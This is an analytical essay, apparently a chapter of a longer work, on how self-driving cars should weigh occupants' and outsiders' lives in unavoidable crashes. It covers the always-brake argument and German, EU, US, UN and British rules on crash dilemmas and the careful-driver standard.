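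Nobody can read the value of the occupant's life from an end-to-end network, but testers could estimate it from how the car behaves. If the car swerves in the worked example, it is acting as if $w$ were below 0.67. If it then brakes when a harder wall raises the occupant's risk from a swerve to 0.50, it is acting as if $w$ were above 0.36. More tests would narrow the range, unless no single weight fitted the car's behaviour. That could happen if the network protected its occupants in one scenario and sacrificed them in a similar one because of the colour of a wall.

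### Always brake?

All these planners compare swerving with braking. Davnall argues that a car shouldn't make the comparison, because hard braking in a straight line is always the least risky response when only one vehicle is involved. Her argument begins with the tyres:

1. In a dilemma, the obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, so a swerve has to be sharp.
2. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering share. The more a car steers, the less it can brake, and the faster it hits whatever it hits.
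3. If the two together demand too much grip, the tyre starts to slide. It then grips less well, and the car may skid or spin.
4. A spinning car may hit something side-on, without the protection of its crumple zone. Davnall cites British figures for drivers: at 30 mph (48 km/h), 3 per cent die in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in an impact on their own side.

According to another study she cites, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.

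A rough calculation shows where this argument is strongest. Use the same dry-road figures as before, and suppose the car has to move two metres sideways to miss a pedestrian. If it puts all its grip into steering, it needs the following distances:

| Speed | To stop by braking | To move two metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 13 m |
| 100 km/h | 54 m | 25 m |

At 50 km/h, a pedestrian must appear between 13 and 15 metres ahead for swerving to avoid a collision that braking would not. Even then, a braking car would have slowed to about 22 km/h or less by the time it hit the pedestrian. These figures overstate the benefit of swerving, because they ignore the time the steering takes to build up and the need to straighten out afterwards. Davnall is therefore almost certainly right about driving in town.

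The case is harder at 100 km/h. The child in Helen's tunnel is 30 metres ahead, a distance at which the car can avoid the child by steering but not by braking. With full braking, the car would still hit the child at about 70 km/h. A full swerve would miss the child but take Helen into the wall at close to 100 km/h. Tyre physics doesn't show which of these terrible outcomes is worse. Davnall could reply that a car should never approach a narrow tunnel at that speed.

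Much of her argument concerns what the car can't detect or predict. A person may be hidden behind two others. Schoolchildren who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of a swerving car. The car would also have to measure the height of the kerb and the grip of the surface, and detect any ditch behind the grass. Hölzer likewise recommends braking until cars can manage such uncertainties, and adds that a car that leaves the road may roll over.

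These are good reasons to set the estimated risk of a swerve high, but a planner could include them in its estimate. The worked example already gives the occupant a 15 per cent chance of dying if the car swerves. Suppose it also underestimates the pedestrian's risk from a swerve, which is really 10 per cent. The car should still swerve if $w$ is below about 0.59. Braking would be best at every value of $w$ only if a swerve were at least as dangerous for the pedestrian as being hit by the braking car. Davnall thinks that cars can't estimate this well enough to justify a swerve, but that is a claim about present sensors and maps, and she accepts that better data might eventually settle some of it.

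A rule of always braking also implies a weighting of lives, even if nobody intends one. In the original example, the occupant's life counts at least twice as much as the pedestrian's. If three pedestrians faced the same risks, her life would count at least six times as much as each of theirs. Predictability may well justify the rule, but drivers who would sacrifice themselves could fairly say that the rule overrides their choice.

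Davnall is more cautious about crashes with several vehicles. In a case she takes from Nyholm and Smids, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can avoid it only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Braking to a halt would do little to soften a collision with a moving truck. Davnall argues only that braking is unlikely to make things worse, because a slower car can turn more sharply and braking gives the truck's driver more time to correct his mistake.

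### What the manufacturers say

Engineers have tended to share Davnall's view of braking. She quotes Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, as saying in 2016 that "the answer is almost always ‘slam on the brakes’".

That year, Christoph von Hugo, a manager responsible for safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, gave a different answer. He told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if one person could be saved for certain, the car should save "the one in the car". He reasoned that if a car sacrificed its occupants to spare other people, nobody could know what would happen to those people next. After newspapers reported that Mercedes would put its customers before pedestrians, its parent company, Daimler, disowned that position and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

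Von Hugo and Davnall both prefer an outcome the car can control to one it can't, but their reasoning leads to different rules. A car could protect its occupants by swerving into a cyclist to avoid a truck, and Davnall's argument about uncertainty wouldn't support that. In the tunnel the two rules give the same result, because a car that brakes in its lane protects Helen and hits the child. Customers could therefore learn very little from Daimler's correction about what a Mercedes would do there. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes but wrote his article as a doctoral candidate, defends braking mainly because it limits uncertainty. He also questions putting people who obeyed the law at risk to protect those who caused the danger by breaking it.

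Another answer is that the dilemma should never arise. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth and says that, in theory, a self-driving car can't get into a situation where an accident is unavoidable. This makes sense as an aim for designers, because slowing down before a blind corner protects a child around the corner more than any rule about whom to hit.

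As a prediction, it is too optimistic. If a child may step out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from about 40 km/h. If the gap is 2 metres ahead, it can stop in time only from about 15 km/h or less. Driving past every row of parked cars at that speed would be very safe, but also very slow. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly say that a car that accepted no risk would never move, which is known as the freezing robot problem. Waymo's cars do sometimes hit people. In Santa Monica in January 2026, one braked from 27 to 10 km/h before it struck a child, according to the company's figures in MotorBox's *Waymo vuole dimostrare che i suoi robotaxi sono più sicuri degli umani*. Careful driving by the car also doesn't stop a truck from leaving its lane.

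Still, an unavoidable collision isn't always a dilemma. When a child appears 2 metres ahead, the car has no time to steer anywhere else. Twohig's claim is more plausible if it means that a careful car will rarely have a choice of victims.

Conflicts between occupants and outsiders can also last much longer than a crash. *Dilemme conceptuel*, an article on a French technology site, reports that a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco in January 2026. For about six minutes, he beat on the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the passengers. The car's software kept it from moving while he was close by. Waymo's support staff wouldn't order it to drive off, and the passengers couldn't take the wheel. The car left only when the man had moved far enough away.

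Fulop was on the phone to the company, so nobody had to presume what the passengers wanted. The car still followed its rule against moving near people, despite their wishes. The rule is probably a good one most of the time, and Waymo says its cars have about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But the case shows that a fixed rule can determine whether a car protects an occupant or an outsider, even when there is plenty of time to ask the occupant.

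### Passing a cyclist

Himmelreich thinks crash dilemmas are unlikely and would focus on ordinary driving instead. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses two of his examples, a car approaching a crossing with a poor view and a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Slowing down for a pedestrian who may not be there makes the crossing safer but delays everyone behind. A manufacturer makes this trade-off for every car that runs its software, rather than case by case as a human driver does.

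Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about a similar case. A car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed, on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe place to pass is in view. The passenger loses 30 seconds for every minute the car stays behind the cyclist. The experts consistently put safety first, but many were willing to bend the traffic rule when strict obedience would defeat its purpose. The researchers used these answers to derive a framework that permits limited departures from the law if the car has a good enough reason.

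The passenger's wishes count here as one reason among several, and she has minutes to state them. A "hurry if it's safe" button would be much easier to justify than an ethical knob, provided the software decided what was safe for the cyclist.

Even a car that stays within its lane distributes risk, for example when it passes between a lorry and a cyclist. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) objects that philosophers study who gets hurt in unavoidable crashes while engineers study how to avoid crashes, although risk depends on both. In his surveys, people cared about the severity of a collision as well as its probability, so a car designed only to minimise the number of collisions wouldn't match their preferences. In the worked example, such a car would have almost no basis for choosing between the paths, because it hits something on either one.

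Himmelreich also objects, in Krügel's summary, that crash dilemmas are about what is morally right, which people will go on disagreeing about, while rules for cars are a political matter and need to be acceptable to most of society. This is a fair warning against treating an answer to the tunnel problem as a regulation. The moral question still matters, though, because citizens negotiating a rule will want reasons for preferring one arrangement to another.

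Keeling defends the dilemmas by arguing that they help to determine how much moral value each outcome has, and this defence doesn't depend on their being common. Those values also matter in ordinary driving. Suppose that when a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving 20 centimetres towards the cyclist lowers the occupant's risk of death by one in a billion and raises the cyclist's by two in a billion. With the same cost formula, the car moves closer to the cyclist if $w$ is above 2/3.

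This is the same threshold as in the worked example, because in both cases the person outside the car gains or loses twice as much as the person inside. A thought experiment about one crash can therefore help set a value that affects millions of safe journeys. If a million cars each passed ten cyclists a day, moving closer to the cyclists would kill about seven more of them a year and save about four occupants.

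Himmelreich's and Keeling's examples are therefore more compatible than their disagreement suggests. The dilemma makes the value easy to think about, and the value has most of its effect in ordinary traffic. But people may not choose the same value for both situations. Helen might set $w$ at 0.7 because she can't bear the thought of her car driving her into a wall, but not want it to crowd a cyclist every morning. Engineers could apply her setting only when a crash is unavoidable, much as the Munich planner ignores comfort and progress when no valid path is left. Her car would then give the cyclist's life the same weight as hers on the way to work, but less than half the weight once it could no longer avoid a crash.

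## What German and European law require

If Helen may want one value in ordinary traffic and another in a crash, someone has to decide which values a manufacturer may offer her. Germany was the first country to legislate on crash dilemmas. In 2016, its transport minister asked a panel of fourteen people for ethical guidelines on automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the panel. Its other members included philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the national motoring club and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. This Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, four of which deal directly with dilemmas:

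- Rule 5 asks engineers to keep dilemmas from arising, for example by improving the brakes, programming cars to drive defensively or limiting where they may go.
- Rule 7 puts human life first when harm is unavoidable. A car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person.
- Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The commission thinks that nobody can standardise these decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
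- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

Even the rule that human life takes priority over property can sometimes lead to more harm. If a car avoids a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker, the spilled oil may hurt more people than hitting the pedestrian would have. The commission still kept the rule because it prevents harm in most cases and a car can apply it, whereas no existing car could work out such consequences.

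The reasons behind rule 8 seem at first to support following the driver's choice. The Ethics Commission imagines a highly automated car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. In the automated car, the programmer makes that choice, and even if he chooses what most people think is right, he is deciding about someone else's death. The commission objects that people would then no longer decide matters of life and death for themselves, and it warns against a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct answer.

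Millar concluded from similar worries that designers should ask the driver, but the commission never proposes a setting. It suggests that a public agency collect lessons from real crashes. That may help in time, but an engineer can't use the suggestion to decide what the car should do on the hillside.

The commission is more definite about self-sacrifice. Nobody may oblige a driver or passenger to die for others, so the state couldn't order every car to hit the wall in Millar's tunnel. But under rule 9, Helen may not sacrifice someone who had no part in creating the risk. The commission doesn't define what counts as having a part. A child on the pavement surely has none, but a child who has run into the road might count as taking part in traffic. If the child in the tunnel is uninvolved, the only outcome that respects both restrictions is one in which Helen chooses to sacrifice herself.

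### What a court may forgive

The German constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court relied on this principle to strike down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The judges held that the state would treat the innocent people on board as mere instruments if it killed them to save others. Most German legal scholars conclude that the state may not offset lives against one another, however many people this would save.

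Criminal law is more lenient with individuals because it separates whether an act was unlawful from whether the person deserves blame for it. If Helen is driving an ordinary car and kills the child to avoid a fatal crash into the wall, she has acted unlawfully. But the German Criminal Code excuses people who break the law to avert an immediate danger to their own life or that of a relative or someone close to them. The excuse can fail if they could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because they caused it. If Helen wasn't speeding, a court might well decide not to punish her.

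That excuse doesn't cover a driver who kills one stranger to save several others, and German lawyers have argued about such cases for over a century. In 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead and on both sides. He thought the law should certainly not punish the motorist for hitting one of them instead of another. In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's tram, Hans Welzel described a runaway goods wagon heading for a crowded passenger train until a railway official diverts it into a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel didn't think the official was culpable.

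A legislature can't claim an excuse of this kind. Its members aren't in danger, they have months to deliberate, and a statute that required cars to drive on would make the killing lawful. When a court excuses Helen, it decides not to punish her but doesn't deny that she wronged the child. The Ethics Commission says in rule 8 that judgements courts reach afterwards, in view of one driver's circumstances, don't readily translate into programming.

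This is a serious problem for a car that copies its driver. If the car hits the child because Helen would have done so, it reproduces an act that German law would at most excuse. The software has no fear for its life that could excuse the act, and Helen wasn't afraid for hers when she set her ethical knob.

### People already in danger

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but may allow software that reduces the number of injuries. It isn't obvious how a car could reduce injuries without offsetting victims. The commission points out that the hijacking case concerned particular passengers on a particular plane, whereas when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims of future crashes will be. A rule that lowers everybody's risk is in everybody's interest beforehand, including the people it later kills. The commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination,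 which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

This resembles Gogoll and Müller's case for a mandatory ethics setting, but the commission is stricter, requiring that the rule reduce the risk to every road user equally. Taken literally, this condition is not met when people travel in different ways, because someone who never walks beside a road faces more risk under such a rule than if every car protected its occupants.

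The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, with a possible exception when all of them are already in danger. If three people are standing in the car's path and steering left would hit only one of them, it seems reasonable to demand that the car take the path that kills the fewest people. If steering left would instead hit someone on the pavement, the car would endanger a person who had been safe. The members couldn't agree on all of this and asked for more research.

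That distinction is hard to apply in a trajectory planner, which works with probabilities. A man standing just outside the car's lane might face a 5 per cent risk of death if the car brakes and a 60 per cent risk if it steers. An engineer would have to decide whether a 5 per cent risk means that he is already in danger, and the rules set no threshold.

The commission classifies any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, but this doesn't automatically make the manufacturer liable. It compares such a killing to a death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. The manufacturer isn't liable for that death if it did everything one could reasonably expect of it to minimise the risk.

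### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021, the German parliament turned some of these rules into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function, which corresponds to level 4, to have an accident-avoidance system. That system must meet three requirements:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each of them is and give human life the highest priority.
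3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

The bill that the German government sent to parliament in March 2021, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, contains the same requirements. It includes the priority of life and the ban on personal distinctions but leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

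A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether the number of lives should count. One death is less harm than three, so a system that has to reduce harm should choose the one death, and the size of a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it. But German courts interpret statutes in the light of the constitution, and on the prevailing view of human dignity, three lives don't outweigh one. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the act follows this Kantian view. They still want the state to say so clearly, because developers and users need to know the rule and companies shouldn't decide it. One of them, Christoph Lütge, had been a member of the commission.

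Kriebitz and colleagues also criticise the act for not defining "personal characteristics". This matters if a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. They question whether obeying the law in a given situation is a characteristic comparable to age, ethnicity or body size. If it isn't, the act doesn't stop a car from counting the jaywalker's life for less. The answer could also decide whether the Munich planner's responsibility principle is legal, because that principle discounts the risk to people who helped to create the danger. Such a discount would fall heavily on small children, who may run into the road without understanding the rules, so age would affect the car's choice even if its software contained no rule about age.

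The government added detail in a decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). The vehicle must detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move and weigh the risks to all the interests affected. It must then carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. When predicting movement, the software must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, but the decree sets no number for weighing one person's risk against another's.

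This procedure may be hard to reconcile with Davnall's advice always to brake in a straight line. A manufacturer could probably follow that advice only by showing that weighing the risks leads to braking, which is debatable at 100 km/h with a child 30 metres ahead.

An annex to the decree contains what German lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", a response to von Hugo's remark about saving "the one in the car". When a vehicle can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering someone else's, its software must not rank the protection of other road users or bystanders below that of the occupants.

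For now, these rules hardly concern private drivers. When the German government estimated the cost of its bill, it assumed that private citizens wouldn't own such vehicles in the foreseeable future. The vehicles may drive only in areas that the authorities have approved, and each needs a technical supervisor. Kriebitz and colleagues describe the act as a proof of concept that parliament will have to change before it suits private traffic. An owner also couldn't add an ethical knob to an approved vehicle without permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority can demand access to the manufacturer's software and algorithms, so it could check them for a hidden preference for the occupants.

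### The right to life

Lando Kirchmair, the legal scholar who also criticised the Munich planner, thinks that the act should have dealt with numbers. He relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies and private individuals have no authority to decide in advance which strangers will die, so the state must regulate crash dilemmas.
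2. Every policy costs lives, including a ban on counting them. If a car carries straight on into five people when it could have turned towards one, four more people die. Choosing at random also costs more lives in the long run.
3. Before a crash, nobody knows whether she will be in the larger group or the smaller one, so everyone has a reason to want a rule that protects the larger.
4. The state's duty to protect life may therefore favour such a rule, even if the people in the smaller group are almost certain to die.

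Kirchmair considers the hijacked plane a misleading comparison. Shooting it down means deliberately killing everyone on board, whereas crash software usually compares probabilities of avoiding harm. He cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used a gas that endangered the hostages as well as the terrorists. The court accepted this because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. But the gas was also meant to save the hostages, as Kirchmair concedes, while hitting one pedestrian to spare five is not meant to save that pedestrian.

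Kirchmair's point about probabilities is persuasive for most crashes. If one path gives a single person a 10 per cent risk and another gives five people a 40 per cent risk each, choosing the first looks like ordinary road safety policy, and few people would call it a sacrifice. The point is much less helpful if the single person is almost certain to die, because the case then differs little from that of the missile. Kirchmair then has to rely on what people would accept before they knew who they would be in the crash. The commission had considered much the same argument and declined to draw his conclusion.

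He thinks Article 2 of the Convention neither prohibits nor requires a rule that favours the larger group, and that the court might leave each country some discretion. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger disagrees. She argues that writing such a rule into software would violate the right to life and human dignity in Austria too, although the Austrian constitution doesn't explicitly guarantee dignity as Germany's does.

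Kirchmair's rule produces a tie in the original tunnel case, so his view of who may decide matters more there. He allows private individuals to make life-and-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. That would cover Helen if she were steering in the tunnel, because her life would be in danger, but it would not obviously cover her choosing a setting in her driveway.

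### The European rule on people outside the car

The European Union has had its own rules on dilemmas since 2022. Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists what a fully automated vehicle must do to gain approval. In an emergency, its automated driving system must brake or steer to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable, and must minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. Two points then limit how it may choose between lives:

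- Under point 2.1.1.1, if a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight them by personal characteristics.
- Under point 2.1.1.2, the system may not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of people inside it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules with effect from 24 March 2026. It changed some definitions, corrected Annex III and added an Annex V on parking. It did not change Annex II, so both points still apply.

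The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles with a fully automated mode, but only for three uses: driving within a predefined area, as a local robotaxi does; driving on a predefined route with fixed end points; and automated valet parking. A vehicle may have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but it may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so an emergency handover at speed is impossible. Level 3 cars such as Helen's come under the UN regulation on lane keeping instead.

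The scheme that began in 2022 also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the whole Union. The UK Government, which studied the regulation because of its effect on Northern Ireland, didn't expect it to cover mass-produced cars for everyday driving. The 2026 amendment prepares for lifting the limit, but only for valet parking at first.

Valet parking is also where a dilemma is least likely. Under the new Annex V, the car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that are in its path or moving into it. Such a strict requirement is practical in a garage, where driving very slowly causes little inconvenience.

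### Which settings remain

Neither European point mentions personal ethics settings, but together they rule out several of those that philosophers have proposed.

| Setting | Does Annex II allow it? |
|---|---|
| Protect the occupants first | No, because it ranks people outside below people inside |
| Spare the young, or another category of people | No, because it uses personal characteristics |
| Minimise legal liability | Not if the software estimates what each victim earns |
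| Count everyone equally | Yes |
| Protect people outside first | Neither point forbids it, but the duty to minimise risk may limit it |

The rule about people outside the car, read most naturally, excludes every position above 0.5 on the continuous ethical knob. A manufacturer might reply that giving a passenger's life a weight of 0.6 doesn't "subordinate" anyone, because the car would still hit a wall to avoid a large enough risk to a pedestrian. That argument seems strained, since the pedestrian's life would count for only two thirds as much as the passenger's. The ban on using personal characteristics would also exclude the voting system built from Moral Machine answers, unless its designers removed the weights for age, sex and similar features.

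Positions below 0.5 rank the passenger below other people, which point 2.1.1.2 doesn't prohibit. The commission's objection to compulsory sacrifice doesn't apply either, if the passenger chose the setting freely. But these positions may conflict with the general duty to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. In the earlier example, Helen lowered the weight of her own life to 0.3 so that her car would hit the wall, although this raised the expected number of deaths from 0.3 to 0.5. An approval authority could reasonably object that the car had not minimised risk.

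That objection would not apply if the two risks were equal and Helen's setting only broke the tie. The law is uncertain for cases in between. Under point 2.1.2, the system should take account of how vulnerable road users are, which gives some support to favouring the child. A self-sacrificing setting is therefore probably lawful in Millar's original tunnel case, but it becomes harder to defend the more it increases the total risk.

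In the vehicles the regulation covers, the person who accepts that risk would usually be a passenger in a company's taxi or shuttle. The company couldn't choose the setting for her, because it would be accepting a risk to her life on her behalf.

It is also unclear how the rule about people outside the car applies to cars with no settings. A car that always brakes in its lane can behave as though its occupant's life counted for more than a pedestrian's. An authority that judges the car by its software will find no preference for the occupant and may approve it, but one that judges it by its behaviour might not. The European points don't specify which test applies. Because they belong to a section on emergencies, it is also unclear whether they cover a car that routinely drives a little closer to cyclists than to lorries.

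### The United States

American regulators addressed crash ethics once, then dropped the subject. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked manufacturers to report voluntarily on 15 topics, including ethics. The agency recognised that a car might be able to protect one person only by putting another at risk, and that its programming would then strongly influence who was hurt. It wanted companies to develop their rules for such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

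The policy thus proposed a way to reach a decision but left the decision open. A company that consulted everybody and then chose to protect its customers would have followed the guidance. In September 2017, the agency replaced the policy with *A Vision for Safety*, whose 12 topics no longer include ethics, privacy or registration.

Kirchmair surveyed American law in 2023 and found no federal or state rule on dilemmas. Arizona's 2021 law is typical of the laws he found. Before running cars without a human driver, a company must give the state a plan for how the police should deal with them. The cars must obey traffic law and meet federal standards, and if the driving system fails, they must reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. These requirements don't settle whom a car should hit when its system is working perfectly but it can't avoid hitting one of two people.

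US federal law also gives the authorities less opportunity to ask how a car would choose in a crash. Manufacturers in Europe need approval before they sell a vehicle, while those in the US certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards. Crash reports required by federal order can show that a car hit a pedestrian, but the order doesn't require the company to disclose what other paths the software evaluated or how it weighed them. In 2025, the agency simplified that order and opened an exemption programme to automated vehicles built in the United States, but neither change addressed whom a car should protect.

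Kirchmair expects manufacturers to avoid the subject unless a law forces them to address it, because no answer to a dilemma helps to sell cars. Daimler's hasty correction of von Hugo suggests Kirchmair is right. If an American company offered Helen an egoistic setting, none of the rules he surveyed would specifically forbid it. If the car then killed the child, the parents could still sue, and a jury would have to decide whether the company should have sold that setting.

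## The competent and careful driver as the legal standard

In that lawsuit, a jury would probably compare Helen's car with a careful human driver, because courts judge ordinary crashes that way. Regulators now judge automated driving systems similarly, by asking what a competent and careful human driver would have done. This imaginary driver was part of traffic law long before cars could steer themselves.

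In British criminal law, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and their own shortcomings don't lower that standard. In the 1971 civil case *Nettleship v Weston*, the English Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of an experienced driver after she hit a lamp post and injured her instructor.

The competent and careful driver doesn't match any of the five readings of the driver's presumed choice. The nearest is Helen's considered choice, since both involve imagining someone calmer and better informed than a real driver in an emergency. But Helen's considered choice would still reflect her own values, while the legal standard specifies the driver's skill and care but almost nothing about how much he values his own life compared with a stranger's.

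### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

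Neither version took effect at once. Regulation 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. Countries that signed the other agreement must each decide how much of the global regulation to put into national law. The law firm Sidley Austin says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

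The January draft's central requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Manufacturers have to show this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its taxi can safely pass a school at drop-off time. It might argue that the taxi slows whenever parked cars hide the pavement, and that it can then stop in time if a child runs out. Its evidence would come from simulations, a test track and real roads. The authority can audit the company and ask for demonstrations or more tests. Once the taxis are in service, the company must monitor them and report safety problems, so that it can correct the safety case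 if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

Few of the requirements are numerical. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, reports that Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Sidley quotes one sentence from the draft about unavoidable crashes: "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". That sentence doesn't specify whose injuries count or how to compare them. In Helen's tunnel, full braking means hitting the child at about 70 km/h, and a full swerve means hitting the wall at close to 100 km/h. An engineer could defend measuring severity by the energy of the impact, which makes braking about half as severe, or by the chance that somebody dies, which may make braking worse because Helen has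 an airbag and a crumple zone and the child has neither.

Another sentence in the draft, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", may indirectly affect the choice of victim. In the case where the truck leaves its lane and heads for a car with five passengers, the truck's driver causes the collision if the car brakes and the truck hits it. But if the car mounts the pavement and hits the elderly man, its own driving arguably causes that collision. A manufacturer that took the sentence literally would therefore have a reason to program the car to brake, even if more people died.

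This helps less in the tunnel, where the car hits something whichever way it goes. The rule's meaning is also disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for the car industry in Washington, complained that the ban is absolute even though the draft acknowledges how complex causation can be. It wanted American regulators to prohibit unreasonable risk instead, since some collisions happen even when the system works properly. The 2022 European regulation is much more explicit about victims, because it limits the use of personal characteristics and the favouring of occupants.

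Negotiators have discussed who counts as a road user. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. A related proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, distinguishes people who know the traffic rules from children and animals, who can't be relied on to behave predictably. Manufacturers would have to allow for this difference in their safety cases where it matters. That would make cars more careful around children, but it wouldn't determine whether a car should hit a child or an adult if it could no longer avoid both.

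### Britain's version

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same imaginary driver. Before the British government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government judges "safely" with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Act requires it to write. The Act sets two aims for the statement:

1. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
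2. Roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

When ministers proposed this standard in 2022, they noted that it is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. A car that is safer than the average driver could meet the second aim by making the roads safer overall, yet still crash in situations where a careful person wouldn't. The first aim is meant to exclude such a car.

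Neither aim concerns how the remaining harm is divided. The two companies' cars would both make the roads safer overall, since they would prevent the same number of deaths, even though they would divide the remaining deaths differently between passengers and pedestrians. Whether both were as safe as a careful driver might depend on whether the authority looked at pedestrians separately. To do that, it would have to decide that the division mattered.

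The statement could address this, since the Act leaves its contents largely to the government. As an early step, the Department for Transport issued a call for evidence in June 2025 on what the statement should contain, including how to interpret the human standard. The government also has to consult interested groups and lay the statement before Parliament. Until a statement takes effect, manufacturers will not know how the authority will measure the competent and careful driver they have to match.

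### Giving the driver a reaction time

An imaginary driver can't take a driving test, so engineers build a reference model, a small program that simulates how he would react. The older UN regulation on lane keeping contains one for a car that cuts in ahead on a motorway. It works as follows:

1. The modelled driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise that the other car is a danger.
2. He needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
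3. His braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the competent and careful driver is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 60 km/h moves into his lane. He closes the gap at 11.1 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 12.8 metres before he starts to brake, 6.2 metres while the braking builds up and 5.1 metres at full braking. He therefore avoids a collision only if the other car is more than about 24 metres ahead when it becomes a danger.

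Engineers can simulate thousands of such cases and sort them into crashes that a careful driver would prevent and crashes that the driver could only make less severe. An automated driving system that has a crash of the first kind performs worse than the careful driver. How the crashes are sorted depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model, such as reaction time and braking rate. A system that started braking after 0.2 seconds, at 8 metres per second squared, would need a gap of only about 10 metres. A system that only matched the modelled driver would therefore have crashes that faster software could avoid.

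This model can only brake hard or do nothing. A real careful driver often notices that a car in the next lane is catching up with a lorry, expects it to pull out, and eases off before it does. The regulation's second model is closer to this behaviour because it can brake gently before a danger becomes acute. Neither model steers around a danger, so neither represents a choice about whom to hit. If a regulator used either one as the benchmark in a crash dilemma, the "careful driver" would always brake in his lane.

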